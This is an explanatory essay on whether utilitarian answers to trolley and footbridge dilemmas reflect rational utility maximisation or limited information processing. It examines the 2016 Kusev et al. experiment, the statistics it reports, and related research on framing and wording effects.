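# Do utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas show rational utility maximisation or limited information processing?

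## The dilemmas and the two meanings of utility

A sacrificial dilemma is a short scenario in which harming one person is the only way to save several others. In the best-known examples, a runaway trolley, or tram, is heading for five people. Philosophers invented these stories to test moral principles, and psychologists have since given them to many thousands of people to study how they make moral judgements. The answers vary with the details of the story, and also seem to vary with how fully the experimenter describes the outcomes. In 2016, the psychologist Petko Kusev and colleagues reported that more people choose to sacrifice the one person when they read what will happen under both options. Some researchers think this shows that people become rational when they have the facts. Others attribute it to wording, or to the shortcuts and compromises people make because they can process only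 a limited amount of information at once.

Psychologists name the two possible answers after two kinds of moral theory. The utilitarian response is to choose the option with fewer deaths. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone equally. The deontological response is to refuse to do the harm even though more people die. Deontological theories, most notably Immanuel Kant's, hold that some acts are wrong no matter how much good they would do.

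Both labels describe only the answer, not the reasoning behind it. The psychologist Paul Conway argues in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, an exchange on a philosophy blog, that it doesn't follow from people giving the utilitarian response that they hold a utilitarian philosophy. He compares it to choosing an apartment over a house, which nobody would explain by a belief in "apartmentness". Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that if half of a sample turns the trolley, that half could have reasoned as utilitarians, but everybody could also have answered at random.

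### The switch and the footbridge

In the original story, from Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the person deciding was the driver of a runaway tram. He could only steer from one narrow track on to another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. Foot took it as obvious that he should steer towards the one. She compared him with a judge facing a mob that holds five hostages and wants a culprit for a crime. The judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Here too one death would save five people, yet most of us would be appalled if the judge went ahead. Foot's explanation was that the driver has only duties not to injure, towards all six men, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge has a duty not to injure the innocent man and a duty to aid the hostages, and in general our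 duty not to harm people is stronger than our duty to aid them.

Thomson (1985) challenged Foot's account in *The Trolley Problem* by replacing the driver with a passer-by standing next to a switch. If the passer-by does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody. Foot's account therefore implies that he should leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought it clear that he may throw it. Psychologists now use this version as the switch case.

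Thomson also introduced the footbridge case, in a 1976 article, and returned to it in 1985. You are standing next to a very fat man on a bridge over the track, and only a heavy weight in its path will stop the trolley. A small shove would send him over the railing, killing him but saving the five. Everyone Thomson asked said that shoving him would be wrong.

Thomson proposed that the two cases differ, even though the count of the dead is the same, because a person may redirect an existing threat from five people to one, provided the means of doing so do not themselves infringe the one's rights. Toppling a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, but moving a trolley on to another track infringes nobody's. She used a third case, the loop, to test another explanation, that pushing the man is wrong because it uses him as a mere means. In the loop, the side track curves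 back towards the five, so the trolley would reach them if the body of the one man did not stop it. The passer-by now needs that man just as the person on the bridge needs the fat man, yet Thomson still thought it permissible to turn the trolley. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and Thomson herself later stopped believing that she had been right to reject Foot's solution, as Graham notes in *Thomson's Trolley Problem* (2017).

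Foot wrote that in real life the driver could hardly ever be certain that the man on the narrow track would die, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on. She set this uncertainty aside by stipulation, because she wanted to know whether a principle held when all else was equal. Psychologists who later used her story in experiments could not be sure that their participants accepted the stipulation.

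### How people answer

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the answers of 70,000 people to the switch, loop and footbridge cases. The answers were collected through the Moral Machine, a website built mainly to survey opinion on self-driving cars. Averaged over countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

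The order of the dilemmas is solid, but the percentages need more care. In the footbridge case, 51% accepted the push, whereas Thomson reported a unanimous no. Awad and colleagues cite other data in which acceptance of such pushes has risen over the decades, to between 45 and 60% among people born after 1990. They also point out that visitors to the site chose to take part, and that of the roughly 20,000 who filled in a survey about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. The 51% may well not hold for people in general.

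Each visitor also saw two pictures side by side, one for each decision, and read what would happen if the man at the switch or on the bridge did nothing and if he acted. The best baseline we have therefore comes from dilemmas that state both outcomes. Awad and colleagues did not test a shorter version, so we cannot tell from their data how much the full description contributed to the 51%.

The answers also seem to depend on something besides the consequences. People were more willing to accept the sacrifice in countries where it is easy to form new relationships, with a correlation of 0.67 for the switch dilemma and 0.64 for the footbridge. Awad and colleagues suggest that approving of the sacrifice makes a person look less trustworthy, which matters more where a lost friend is hard to replace. If that is right, some of the difference between countries reflects social pressure and has little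 to do with how well people follow the arithmetic.

### Utility as welfare and utility as preference

The word "utility" has two meanings in this debate, and a good part of the disagreement depends on keeping them apart.

The older meaning of utility, from ethics, is welfare. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, judged acts by the pleasure and pain they produce for everyone affected, with no special weight for the person choosing. A utilitarian adds up welfare across people, and a count of lives is only a proxy for that sum. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, give the example of a lone man on the side track who is a biochemist about to cure a deadly disease. A utilitarian who knew this should save him and let the five die, although a psychologist would score the choice as deontological.

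The other meaning comes from decision theory, the formal study of choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Leonard Savage, gave a mathematical basis. In their sense, a utility is a number that represents a person's preferences, with a higher number for an option she wants more. She can prefer anything, as long as her preferences are consistent in the ways the theory's axioms require. She maximises utility if she chooses as if she were seeking the highest number, whether her preferences are selfish or selfless.

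Suppose Ines dislikes deaths, but dislikes pushing people to their deaths much more. We can represent her preferences by subtracting one point for each death and another hundred for each person she pushes.

| Ines's option | Deaths | Score by lives lost | Ines's own utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Push the man | 1 | −1 | −101 |
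| Do not push | 5 | −5 | −5 |

Ines turns the trolley but refuses to push. Both times she picks the option with the highest utility for her, so she maximises utility in the decision-theoretic sense. She also rejects utilitarianism, because on the footbridge she knowingly takes the outcome with four more deaths, and would do it again. The penalty of 100 for pushing is arbitrary, and any penalty above four would give the same two choices. At 100, she would push if 102 people were on the track. A larger penalty would represent someone who would push only to save even more people.

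Martin and colleagues, among them Kusev, move from one meaning of utility to the other without saying so. They present maximising utility as the shared premise of Bentham's ethics and normative decision theory. When fuller descriptions bring more utilitarian responses, they call this a boost to utility maximisation and describe the choices as rational. They also describe the gap between switch and footbridge as a puzzle for normative theorists, since the options have identical utilities. The options are identical in lives lost, but they differ in utility for Ines, and her two answers are consistent. We can't tell from the table whether real people who answer as she does have preferences as orderly as hers.

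Thomson had used the word even more loosely. In her article, a person who turns the trolley "maximizes utility" because he brings about a net saving of four lives. She borrowed the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's phrase that rights "trump" utilities, meaning that such a saving does not by itself justify killing someone. One can disagree with her about rights, but her position is a moral one, and someone who holds it does not make a mistake in reasoning simply by declining to save the larger number.

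### Emotion, effort and what comes to mind

Psychologists approached the puzzle by asking what happens in people when they answer. Greene and colleagues (2001) started most of the later work with *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*. They proposed that the thought of pushing a man to his death triggers a strong automatic emotion, while the thought of throwing a switch does not. They called dilemmas like the first personal and the rest impersonal. Roughly, the harm in a personal dilemma is done by bodily force and in an impersonal one at a distance. More exactly, they counted a dilemma as personal if the act was likely to cause serious bodily harm, to a particular person or group, and did not merely deflect an existing threat onto someone else. The last condition follows Thomson.

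From this, Greene and colleagues predicted how long people would take to answer. Most people feel that the push in the footbridge dilemma is wrong and can simply answer no. Those who answer yes have to overcome that feeling, which should slow them down. The researchers compared this to the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. Impersonal dilemmas provoke little feeling to overcome, so a yes should take no longer than a no.

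Greene and colleagues scanned the brains of nine undergraduates in each of two experiments while the students judged 60 dilemmas. During the personal dilemmas, areas that earlier work had tied to emotion were more active, and areas tied to working memory were less active. In the second experiment, the students were indeed slower to call a personal harm appropriate than to call it inappropriate, and the other dilemmas showed no such difference. Nine people is a very small sample, and Quinlan and Cohen think the usual interpretation of the timing data has since been discredited. Greene and colleagues called their conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and said they had not shown any judgement to be right or wrong.

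Dual-process theory, the view that moral judgements come from a fast, automatic process and a slow, controlled one, grew out of this work over the next few years. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* describes the later version, in which intuitive emotional responses drive mainly deontological judgements and controlled reasoning supports judgements that aim at the greater good. The 2001 paper had been mostly about emotion. Quinlan and Cohen observe that it never explained why people would want to save the larger number, a preference that seemed to need no explanation.

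If a utilitarian answer takes effort, we need to know how much of that effort goes into resisting a feeling and how much into working out what will happen. Kahneman's *A perspective on judgment and choice* (2003) defines accessibility as the ease with which thoughts come to mind, and uses it to explain framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are described differently. In the footbridge case as Greene and colleagues print it, one consequence is less accessible because it is left unstated. Readers are told that the stranger will die if pushed, but not that he will live if left alone. They can easily work this out, but the thought still has to come to mind.

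In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued for the wider idea of bounded rationality. He held that people lack the time, memory or computing power to compare every option in full, and that they commonly look until they find one that is good enough. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) applied the term to his work with Amos Tversky on beliefs and choices formed quickly and with little reflection. A bounded reasoner may go wrong by skipping a step, but may also be right to skip it if it takes more effort than it is worth.

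### What is in dispute

Fuller descriptions change people's answers, which raises three questions: why this happens, whether the new answers are more rational than the old ones, and whether engineers should build machines, such as self-driving cars, to act on them. Explaining why the answers change does not by itself settle whether the new ones are more rational, and someone could accept that they are and still not want a car to follow them.

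There are three main explanations for why a full description of a dilemma changes people's answers. The first is that it removes uncertainty. People who read a short version may doubt that the man's body will stop the trolley, or wonder whether the five might jump clear (compare Foot's foothold). The second is that the wording affects them. On this reading the facts were already clear, and the longer text only makes the five deaths more prominent or makes doing nothing sound like a choice that also has victims. The third is that the full description saves effort. On this reading people could have worked out the missing half of the story, but many did not bother, and the experimenter has now done it for them.

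Each of these has different implications for rationality. Someone who has lost a real doubt knows more than before, so their new answer is arguably better informed. Someone swayed only by emphasis has given two answers to the same problem, and it isn't obvious which to trust. Whether saving effort was rational depends on whether the thinking was worth doing, and for a made-up trolley problem it may not have been. These points concern decision-theoretic rationality and don't show that Ines ought to push if she is fully informed and has all the time she wants.

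Martin and colleagues point out that people will have to decide in advance what an autonomous vehicle does when it cannot avoid a collision, and that manufacturers, lawmakers and buyers may each want something different. Anyone using surveys to guide that decision would have to choose how to describe the crash to respondents, and if the 2016 result holds, that choice will affect the survey results.

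## The experiment that described both outcomes in full

The usual footbridge text does not mention that the man will live if he isn't pushed. People are then asked only whether pushing him is appropriate, not whether it would be appropriate to let the five die. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2016), in *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions*, argued that such wording leaves out half of the problem. They expected people who read about both halves to choose to save the five more often.

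### Eight versions of one choice

The researchers recruited 299 people through online survey panels and paid them £1 each. The average age was 49, and 170 were women. Each person read one dilemma and made one choice, so nobody could compare versions.

In most earlier experiments, the person beside the track had a switch and the person on the footbridge had to push, so nobody could tell whether the place or the push affected people's answers. Kusev and colleagues wrote two new stories to separate these effects. In one, a workman stands near the track and you can push him in front of the trolley. In the other, a workman hangs from a rope, painting the footbridge, and you can hit a switch that lowers him on to the track. They called any killing by a push personal and any killing by a switch impersonal, a simpler distinction than the one Greene and colleagues had drawn.

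That made four stories (trolley or footbridge, push or switch), each with either a partial or a full description. The full description added two sentences about what would happen if the reader did not act, and it came with a different question. Psychologists call this a 2 × 2 × 2 design because it has three features with two settings each.

Kusev and colleagues scored a choice to save the five as "rational" and a refusal as "irrational". They took this definition from consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts only by their results, and the experiment could not test it. In their subtitle, they write that poor accessibility of the utilitarian facts "makes judges irrational", but they observed only that fewer people chose to save the five. Someone like Ines, who would turn a trolley but wouldn't push a person, would count as irrational on the footbridge even if her preferences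 were consistent.

### What people chose

Under the partial description, 43 of 160 people (27%) gave the utilitarian response, compared with 116 of 139 (83%) under the full description. The counts for each story were as follows.

| Story | Partial description | Full description |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley, switch | 21 of 40 (53%) | 35 of 36 (97%) |
| Footbridge, switch | 14 of 37 (38%) | 28 of 34 (82%) |
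| Trolley, push | 4 of 43 (9%) | 29 of 34 (85%) |
| Footbridge, push | 4 of 40 (10%) | 24 of 35 (69%) |

Describing both outcomes in full raised acceptance in all four stories. In the footbridge story where people had to push, the classic hard case, it rose from one person in ten to more than two in three. These changes are very large for a psychology experiment, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

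Once the researchers had separated the place from the push, the place made no significant difference, but the push still did. Taking both places together, 45% of people accepted the sacrifice by switch under the partial description and 10% accepted it by push. Under the full description, the figures were 90% and 77%. The gap shrank from 36 percentage points to 13, but people remained less willing to push. With about 70 people on each side, a gap of 13 points is only just distinguishable from chance, so we shouldn't rely on its exact size. The gap may also have shrunk partly because the switch figure had little room left to rise.

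Kusev and colleagues summarised the effect of the description as an odds ratio of 19.26. The odds of a utilitarian response are the number of people who gave it divided by the number who did not. Under the full description the odds were 116 to 23, or about 5.0, and under the partial description they were 43 to 117, or about 0.37. Dividing the first by the second gives 13.7, not 19.26. (Neither number means that 14 or 19 times as many people chose to save the five. The share roughly tripled.)

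The higher figure comes from a logistic regression, a statistical model used here to estimate the effect of the description while holding constant whether people had to push. With a switch, the odds went from 35:42 to 63:7, a ratio of 10.8. With a push, they went from 8:75 to 53:16, a ratio of 31. The model assumes that the ratio is the same in both cases, so its estimate, 19.26, falls between the two.

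The crude ratio is lower because it combines people who faced very different choices. Under the partial description, the odds were 0.83 with a switch and 0.11 with a push. The geometric mean of those odds is 0.30, but the odds for the combined group are 0.37. Under the full description, the geometric mean is 5.5 and the combined odds are 5.0. Combining the groups moves both figures towards even odds, so the ratio between them is smaller. Both ratios are correct, but the crude ratio describes the change across the whole sample, while the model's ratio describes the change for people facing the same kind of act.

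A third number in the article, 31.67, needs more caution. It appears as the main effect of the full description in the researchers' first model, but it is the effect for only the trolley story with a switch. Only one of the 36 people given the full description of that story refused, and if one more had refused, the ratio would have been about 15. The article also gives 31.11 as the upper limit of the interval around 19.26, which is probably a misprint. Intervals of this kind extend by the same factor above and below the estimate, so with a lower limit of 10.00, the upper limit should be about 37.

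### How long they took

The computer recorded two times for each person. Study time was how long the participant took to read the story and click "next". Response time was how long they then took to answer the question, with the story still on the screen.

People took about 7 seconds on average to answer after the full description, compared with 10 to 13 seconds after the partial one. They were faster even though the new question and its two options took longer to read than the old question.

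Kusev and colleagues used the response times to challenge Greene and colleagues, who had argued that people who accept a push are slow because they have to overcome an emotional reaction. After the partial description, people who accepted the push were slower, as expected, typically taking about 17 seconds, while those who refused took about 9. With a switch, those who accepted were faster, at roughly 8 seconds compared with 12 for those who refused. (The times here are converted from the logarithms reported in the article.) After the full description, people who accepted the sacrifice typically took 6 seconds and those who refused took 9. Kusev and colleagues concluded that the supposed emotional interference was an artefact of partial information.

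They explained the slow answers by uncertainty instead. They suggested that if a description leaves something out, readers imagine other ways the story might end, which takes time and makes them less likely to choose the sacrifice. A complete description would leave readers less to imagine, so more of them would choose the sacrifice, and they would decide faster.

The evidence on emotion is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Only eight people accepted a push after the partial description, so the slow acceptances that the full description supposedly eliminated came from those eight. The researchers also found Greene's pattern in the group with the partial description but not in the group with the full one. To show that the description made the difference, they needed to show that the two groups differed from each other, but their test for this, a three-way interaction between description,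 type of act and choice, was not significant. They did find that the full description shortened the time for accepting the sacrifice more than the time for refusing it.

The faster answers also came after longer reading. Adding the average study and response times gives the total time, in seconds, that people spent on each dilemma.

| Story | Partial: reading + answering | Full: reading + answering |
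|---|---|---|
| Trolley, switch | 28.43 + 13.43 = 41.86 | 34.55 + 7.25 = 41.80 |
| Footbridge, switch | 31.38 + 13.15 = 44.53 | 36.46 + 7.62 = 44.08 |
| Trolley, push | 21.63 + 10.51 = 32.14 | 30.01 + 7.15 = 37.16 |
| Footbridge, push | 25.56 + 12.19 = 37.75 | 32.10 + 7.25 = 39.35 |

People spent about the same total time on both versions of the switch dilemma, and longer on the full version of the push dilemma. Individual times varied widely, so a difference of a second or two means little, but there is no sign that the full description saved time overall.

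The full text is about 35 words longer, so people needed some extra time to read it. They could also start deciding while they read. Someone who has weighed one death against five before clicking "next" will answer quickly, and the computer will have recorded the weighing as study time. People with the partial text may have done the same weighing after they saw the question. The short response times could therefore reflect either less thinking or the same amount of thinking done earlier.

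### What else the full version changed

Kusev and colleagues published all eight texts in a supplement, *Accessibility in Moral Judgments*. Here are the two versions of the footbridge story with a push.

| | Partial version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| If you push | One dies, five live | One dies, five live |
| If you do not push | Five die | Five die (stated twice), one lives |
| The man beside you | A very large stranger | A very large workman |
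| What you have to judge | Whether it is appropriate to push the stranger to save the five | Which of two options is more appropriate |
| Possible answers | "Yes" or "No" | Sacrificing one to save five, or sacrificing five to save one |

The partial text is less one-sided than Kusev and colleagues suggest. Readers learn from the first sentence that the trolley will kill five workmen if it stays on course, and later that pushing the man will kill him and save them. The text omits only one of the four outcomes, the man's survival if nobody pushes him, which readers can work out at once because nothing else threatens him. By this count, a quarter of the scenario is unavailable, rather than the half that the researchers describe.

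The added sentences therefore mostly restate what people already know. They also present staying put as an action. The full text first states that the only way to save the lone workman is not to push him, and then that "the five workmen will die if you do this", where "this" refers to standing still.

The two descriptions differed more in the question than in the story. People given the partial description had to judge one act on its own, and the question mentioned the push or the switch, depending on the story. People given the full description had to choose between two options, neither of which mentioned a push or a switch. To refuse, they had to select "Sacrifice five workmen in order to save one workman".

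A summary by the Psychonomic Society, an association of experimental psychologists, calls the added text the critical addition, though it also mentions the new question. The design can't show that the text mattered more than the question, because the longer text always came with the new question and the shorter text with the old one.

### What each change could do by itself

The extra text could make the five deaths more vivid, since readers read about them again just before they choose. It could also settle a real doubt, such as whether the five might jump clear. *Uncertainty and utilitarian moral decision-making* (Alzahrani, 2016), a doctoral thesis by one of the article's co-authors, lists other doubts a reader might have, such as whether the push might end up killing all six people or lead to a fight on the bridge. The added sentences do nothing to settle these. Both versions say that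 the man's body will stop the trolley and the five will be saved, which is the only assurance that the push will work. Neither the article nor the thesis measured what participants believed would happen, so uncertainty remains a guess about why they answered as they did.

Replacing a yes-or-no question with a choice between options could increase the number of utilitarian responses even if nobody changed their mind. A participant might think that pushing the man would be wrong but that letting five people die would be worse. She can consistently say no when asked whether pushing him is appropriate, and still choose it when asked which option is *more* appropriate. If many participants thought this way, the experiment would provide little evidence about irrationality under partial information.

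Describing refusal as sacrificing five workmen could also affect people's answers. Foot distinguished between injuring people and failing to aid them, and someone who refuses to push may be relying on that distinction. The answer option removes it by using the same verb for both choices, so someone who only declines to kill a man must endorse sacrificing five people for his sake. Few people would describe their own view that way, and some who would readily have clicked "No" may have hesitated to click this option.

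The answer options also don't mention the push. The reader still has the story on the screen, but the words she selects are the same whether she would be pushing a man off a bridge or pressing a switch. If people are reluctant to push partly because they have to say yes to a push, the new question would weaken that reluctance. This could partly explain why the gap between the two kinds of act narrowed.

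Turning the stranger into a workman probably mattered less. A workman on the line might seem to have accepted some of the risks of the railway, which a passing stranger has not. But the story makes this change only in the footbridge dilemma with a push. In the trolley story with a push, the victim is a workman in both texts (although the partial question calls him a stranger), and acceptance rose from 9% to 85%. In the switch stories he is a workman throughout, and acceptance still rose by more than 40 percentage points.

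In the trolley story with a switch, the lone workman's "large body will stop the trolley", which brings the story closer to Thomson's loop. This detail is in both versions, so it can't explain the rise, but it limits what the experiment can show about the ordinary switch case. It may be one reason why only 53% accepted the sacrifice under the partial description, when 81% of Moral Machine visitors accepted it in the ordinary switch case, though the two groups also differed in many other ways.

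The Moral Machine also offers a rough comparison for the footbridge. Of its visitors, who read both outcomes, 51% accepted the push, compared with 69% of people given the full description in the 2016 experiment. The samples are again too different for a firm conclusion, but we would expect the higher figure if the new answer options had themselves increased acceptance.

Kusev and colleagues have a reasonable reply to much of this. They introduced the new question openly, as a further way of making both options equally accessible, and never claimed to have changed only the story. They could say that a question about the push alone is one-sided and that a fair question has to name both courses of action. Five people do die if the push is refused, whatever we call the refusal, and if people back away from refusing once it is described by its consequences, the old wording obscured those consequences.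 They could add that the effect appeared in every story, and that the usual wording has shaped half a century of conclusions about what people find acceptable.

This is a good defence of asking both questions, but a weaker defence of the explanation. If the old question shielded people from the facts, the new one may bias them in the other direction, because "sacrifice" is not a neutral word for doing nothing. A more neutral pair of options would be to push the man, in which case he dies and the five live, or not to push him, in which case the five die and he lives. An experimenter could then give each combination of the two stories and two kinds of question to a separate group to see how much of the rise comes from the extra text, but the 2016 article reports no such test.

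### Related experiments in Alzahrani's thesis

Neither the article nor the thesis contains an independent replication, in which other researchers repeat the experiment with new participants. The thesis, which Kusev supervised, does contain nine related online experiments with 160 to 303 people each. Most of the materials are the same or nearly the same.

Experiment 2, the one most like the published experiment, had 303 participants and compared the partial description with a full description that also had pictures of both outcomes. Utilitarian responses were again more common with the full version. However, several of the statistics for the partial description match those in the article to the last digit. Alzahrani and her co-authors appear to have reused the same people as the comparison group, so only the group with the full description and pictures would have been new. This makes the result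 weaker support than it seems.

She tested pictures separately in Experiment 1. All 181 participants read the partial text and answered yes or no, but some also saw either one picture of the act or three pictures showing the situation, the act and its result. The pictures made no significant difference to their choices. However, the pictures showed only the sacrifice, so they didn't supply the quarter of the story missing from the text.

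Pictures of the same kind had a strong effect in Experiment 4, where 180 people rated the sacrifice from 1 (appropriate) to 10 (inappropriate). The average rating was 7.3 with text alone, 5.2 with one picture and 3.9 with three. Ratings changed this much even though the pictures added no facts about what would happen if the reader refused, which was the information Kusev and colleagues thought was missing. The pictures may have convinced people that the plan would succeed, or drawn attention to the five survivors.

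Experiment 5 comes closest to holding the question constant. Participants rated both sacrificing one person to save five and sacrificing five to save one, and Alzahrani scored them as rational if they rated the first as more appropriate. Since the score depends on comparing the two ratings, people in both groups must have given both. The fuller description still raised the odds of a "rational" score by a factor of 9.4, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 28. That counts against the idea that the 2016 result came entirely from the new question. But the fuller description again included pictures, and Experiment 4 had shown how much pictures could affect ratings. The scoring also counted people as irrational if they rated both options the same, which is harsh on those who thought both were terrible.

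In Experiment 3, 167 people each answered all eight versions of the dilemma, four with the partial description and four with full text and pictures. The odds of a utilitarian response were about 25 times higher with the full versions. This is hard to explain if people refuse only because they lack facts. Somebody who has read a full version knows what happens to the lone workman if nobody touches him, and should remember it when a partial version comes up a minute later. If only knowledge mattered, the difference should shrink as people worked through the set. Alzahrani could reply that people may know a fact without thinking of it at that moment. Analysing the responses by order would help, because some participants will have seen several partial versions before any full one.

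In the same experiment, people who chose the sacrifice answered faster with the fuller description than with the partial one, but people who refused it answered more slowly. If the fuller description merely removed uncertainty, we might expect both groups to answer faster. The slower refusals would make more sense if people found it uncomfortable to click on an option that says they are sacrificing five workmen, although the experiment didn't test this.

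Alzahrani also varied what was on the tracks. In Experiment 9, 203 participants considered dilemmas involving workmen, cats in transparent cages, and television sets, presented with either partial text or full text and pictures. Full text and pictures raised the odds of choosing to save the larger number by a factor of 7.8 for humans, 13.5 for cats and 3.5 for televisions.

She took this as evidence that uncertainty affects decisions of every kind. The television result also makes it harder to explain the effect as a conflict between duty and welfare. Nobody has a duty not to harm a television, and its owner would presumably rather lose one than five. If people are more willing to break one television to save five when they read the longer version, the shorter version must put some of them off for a reason unrelated to killing. They may not have worked out the consequences, or they may have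 found it odd to call pushing a television on to a railway track "appropriate". Either reason could also have reduced the number who agreed to push the man.

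## Added facts and changed wording in other studies

Kusev and colleagues changed the story and the question together, so we can't tell which change affected people's answers. Other experiments come closer to changing one thing at a time. An experimenter can add a fact, such as that the man on the footbridge is the reader's brother. She can restate something readers already know or could easily work out, such as that he will live if nobody pushes him. Or she can relabel an option, as Kusev and colleagues did when they called a refusal to push "sacrificing" five workmen.

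People can have a good reason to change their answer when they learn a new fact, but restating a fact gives a reason only to those who had missed it. Describing the same facts with a new label shouldn't give anyone a reason, unless readers take the label as a hint about the facts. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether they do.

### The disease problem

That argument began with a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. The United States is preparing for an unusual "Asian disease" that experts expect to kill 600 people, and the reader has to choose between two programmes to fight it. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, set out the two versions and the results:

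| Version | Sure programme | Gamble | Chose the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Lives lost | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

The sure programme is the same in both rows, because if 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die. The gamble is also the same in both rows, and it too saves 200 people on average. Someone who prefers the sure programme in one version should prefer it in the other, yet the share who chose it differed by 50 percentage points.

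However, the descriptions of the sure programmes cover only some of the 600 people, while those of the gambles cover all of them. For example, readers are told that 200 will survive but have to infer what happens to the other 400. When the psychologist Anton Kühberger added the missing information to such options in 1995, the framing effect weakened or disappeared.

David Mandel argued in 2014 that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", much as "two years' experience required" in a job advert means at least two years. On that reading, the two versions describe different programmes. Saving at least 200 people is better than a gamble that saves 200 on average, and losing at least 400 is worse than a gamble that loses 400 on average. Somebody who cared only about the number of survivors would therefore take the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second,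 as most people did, without being inconsistent.

Chick, Reyna and Corbin defended fuzzy-trace theory in a 2016 reply. The theory holds that people decide mainly by the gist of their options and much less by the exact numbers. The gist of the first version is a choice between saving some people and perhaps saving nobody, which favours the sure programme. The gist of the second is a choice between some people dying and perhaps nobody dying, which favours the gamble. This explanation does not depend on readers misreading "200", so the effect should persist when they know that the number is exact. Chick and colleagues reported that it did.

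Kühberger's result fits both accounts. Adding that 400 people will not be saved rules out the "at least" reading, but it also adds deaths to the gist of an option that had mentioned only survivors. A cleaner test would state that the number saved is exact, without mentioning the other 400.

We can learn only a limited amount about the footbridge dilemma from the disease problem. Adding the missing facts to the disease problem brings two groups' answers closer together, whereas adding them to the footbridge story moved everybody towards the same answer. The missing part of the footbridge story also contains no number to misread, since the man either lives or dies. But if Chick and colleagues are right, people can understand all the facts and still respond to the wording.

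### Killing one or saving five

Petrinovich and O'Neill applied this kind of relabelling to the trolley problem in 1996. McDonald and colleagues report that more participants in that study agreed to act when the options were worded in terms of saving people than in terms of killing them, although the same people lived and died under both wordings.

In the 2016 experiment, both questions mentioned saving five people, but only the new one used an unfavourable label for refusing. We would expect this label to increase acceptance, based on the earlier research, but we need to know by how much.

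McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same moral scenario in positive and negative terms. They left out any experiment that also changed the facts. When separate groups read the two wordings, the average difference was 0.50 standard deviations (*d*). For a yes-or-no choice, this is roughly the difference between 39% and 61% saying yes. The effect also appeared when the same people saw both wordings.

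The true average is probably smaller. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the published record, and suspiciously many results were right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers included estimates for the missing studies, the average fell to 0.22, or about 45% against 55%.

We can put the 2016 result on the same scale by taking the natural logarithm of its odds ratio and multiplying by √3/π. The crude odds ratio of 13.7 gives 2.62 × 0.55, or about 1.4, which is nearly three times the average wording effect before the correction and more than six times the average after it. This is a point in favour of Kusev and colleagues, because relabelling would need to have had an unusually large effect to explain the 2016 result on its own.

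However, the original disease result comes to about 1.2 on this scale, and the average for all experiments with the unaltered disease problem is only 0.55. Effects are often much larger when first reported than in later studies, and nobody has independently repeated the 2016 experiment. That experiment also replaced a yes-or-no question with a comparison, which is a bigger change than most in the meta-analysis.

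Answers can also become more utilitarian when people read the dilemma in a foreign language. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples with 9,672 participants and found an average shift of 0.23 standard deviations towards the utilitarian answer. The shift was 0.32 in personal dilemmas, but there was no reliable shift in impersonal ones. A foreign language adds no facts and, if anything, presumably makes the existing ones harder to take in. The shift may instead come from a weaker emotional response to the story.

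The effect of using a foreign language doesn't seem to be the same as the framing effect in the disease problem. In *The affect of negativity* (2021), framing effects were equally large in people's native language and in a foreign one, but answers to the footbridge dilemma were more utilitarian in the foreign language. So there is more than one way to change people's answers without giving them new information.

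### Complete stories with a plain question

If the missing facts are what hold people back, a complete story should produce many utilitarian answers even when the question is neutral. An experiment designed for another purpose comes close to testing this. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Bazerman and two co-authors (2017) asked 300 people online about a runaway boxcar. Some participants read that if they did nothing, the boxcar would kill five workmen, and that a large worker on a platform above the track was in no danger from it. These participants could flip a switch to open a trap door under him. He would die, and his body would slow the boxcar enough for the five to escape.

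These readers knew what would happen to all six people under either choice, including the lone man's survival, which the partial description used in 2016 left out. The researchers asked what they would do, and they could choose to flip the switch or not to flip it. Only 41% chose to flip it. In a second experiment the figure was again 41%, and it was 38% among people asked what they *should* do.

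In the closest story from 2016, where a switch lowers a workman on to the track, 38% accepted the sacrifice under the partial description and 82% under the full one. Readers of the trap-door story had complete facts but answered like the people with partial facts. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different pools of participants and the stories differ in some details, but it suggests that much of the rise in 2016 came from the new question and its answer options.

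Barak-Corren and Bazerman were mainly interested in what happens when people consider two dilemmas at once. A second group read about a boxcar heading for three workmen and a switch that could divert it on to a side track, where it would kill one workman. A third group read about both emergencies happening together, with time to flip only one switch.

| Choice | One dilemma alone | Both together |
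|---|---|---|
| Drop the man, saving five | 41% | 45% |
| Divert the boxcar, saving three | 75.5% | 18.1% |
| Do nothing | 59% (drop) or 24.5% (divert) | 37.2% |

Diverting the boxcar was the popular choice when people judged it alone, but the least popular when they saw it beside the alternative. Most of the people who would have diverted it apparently wanted either to save as many lives as possible or to harm nobody. But the share who chose to save five hardly changed, even though people now saw the two numbers side by side. Barak-Corren and Bazerman suggest that people had already noticed the trade-off between lives when they read a single dilemma. If so, making the numbers more accessible would have little effect.

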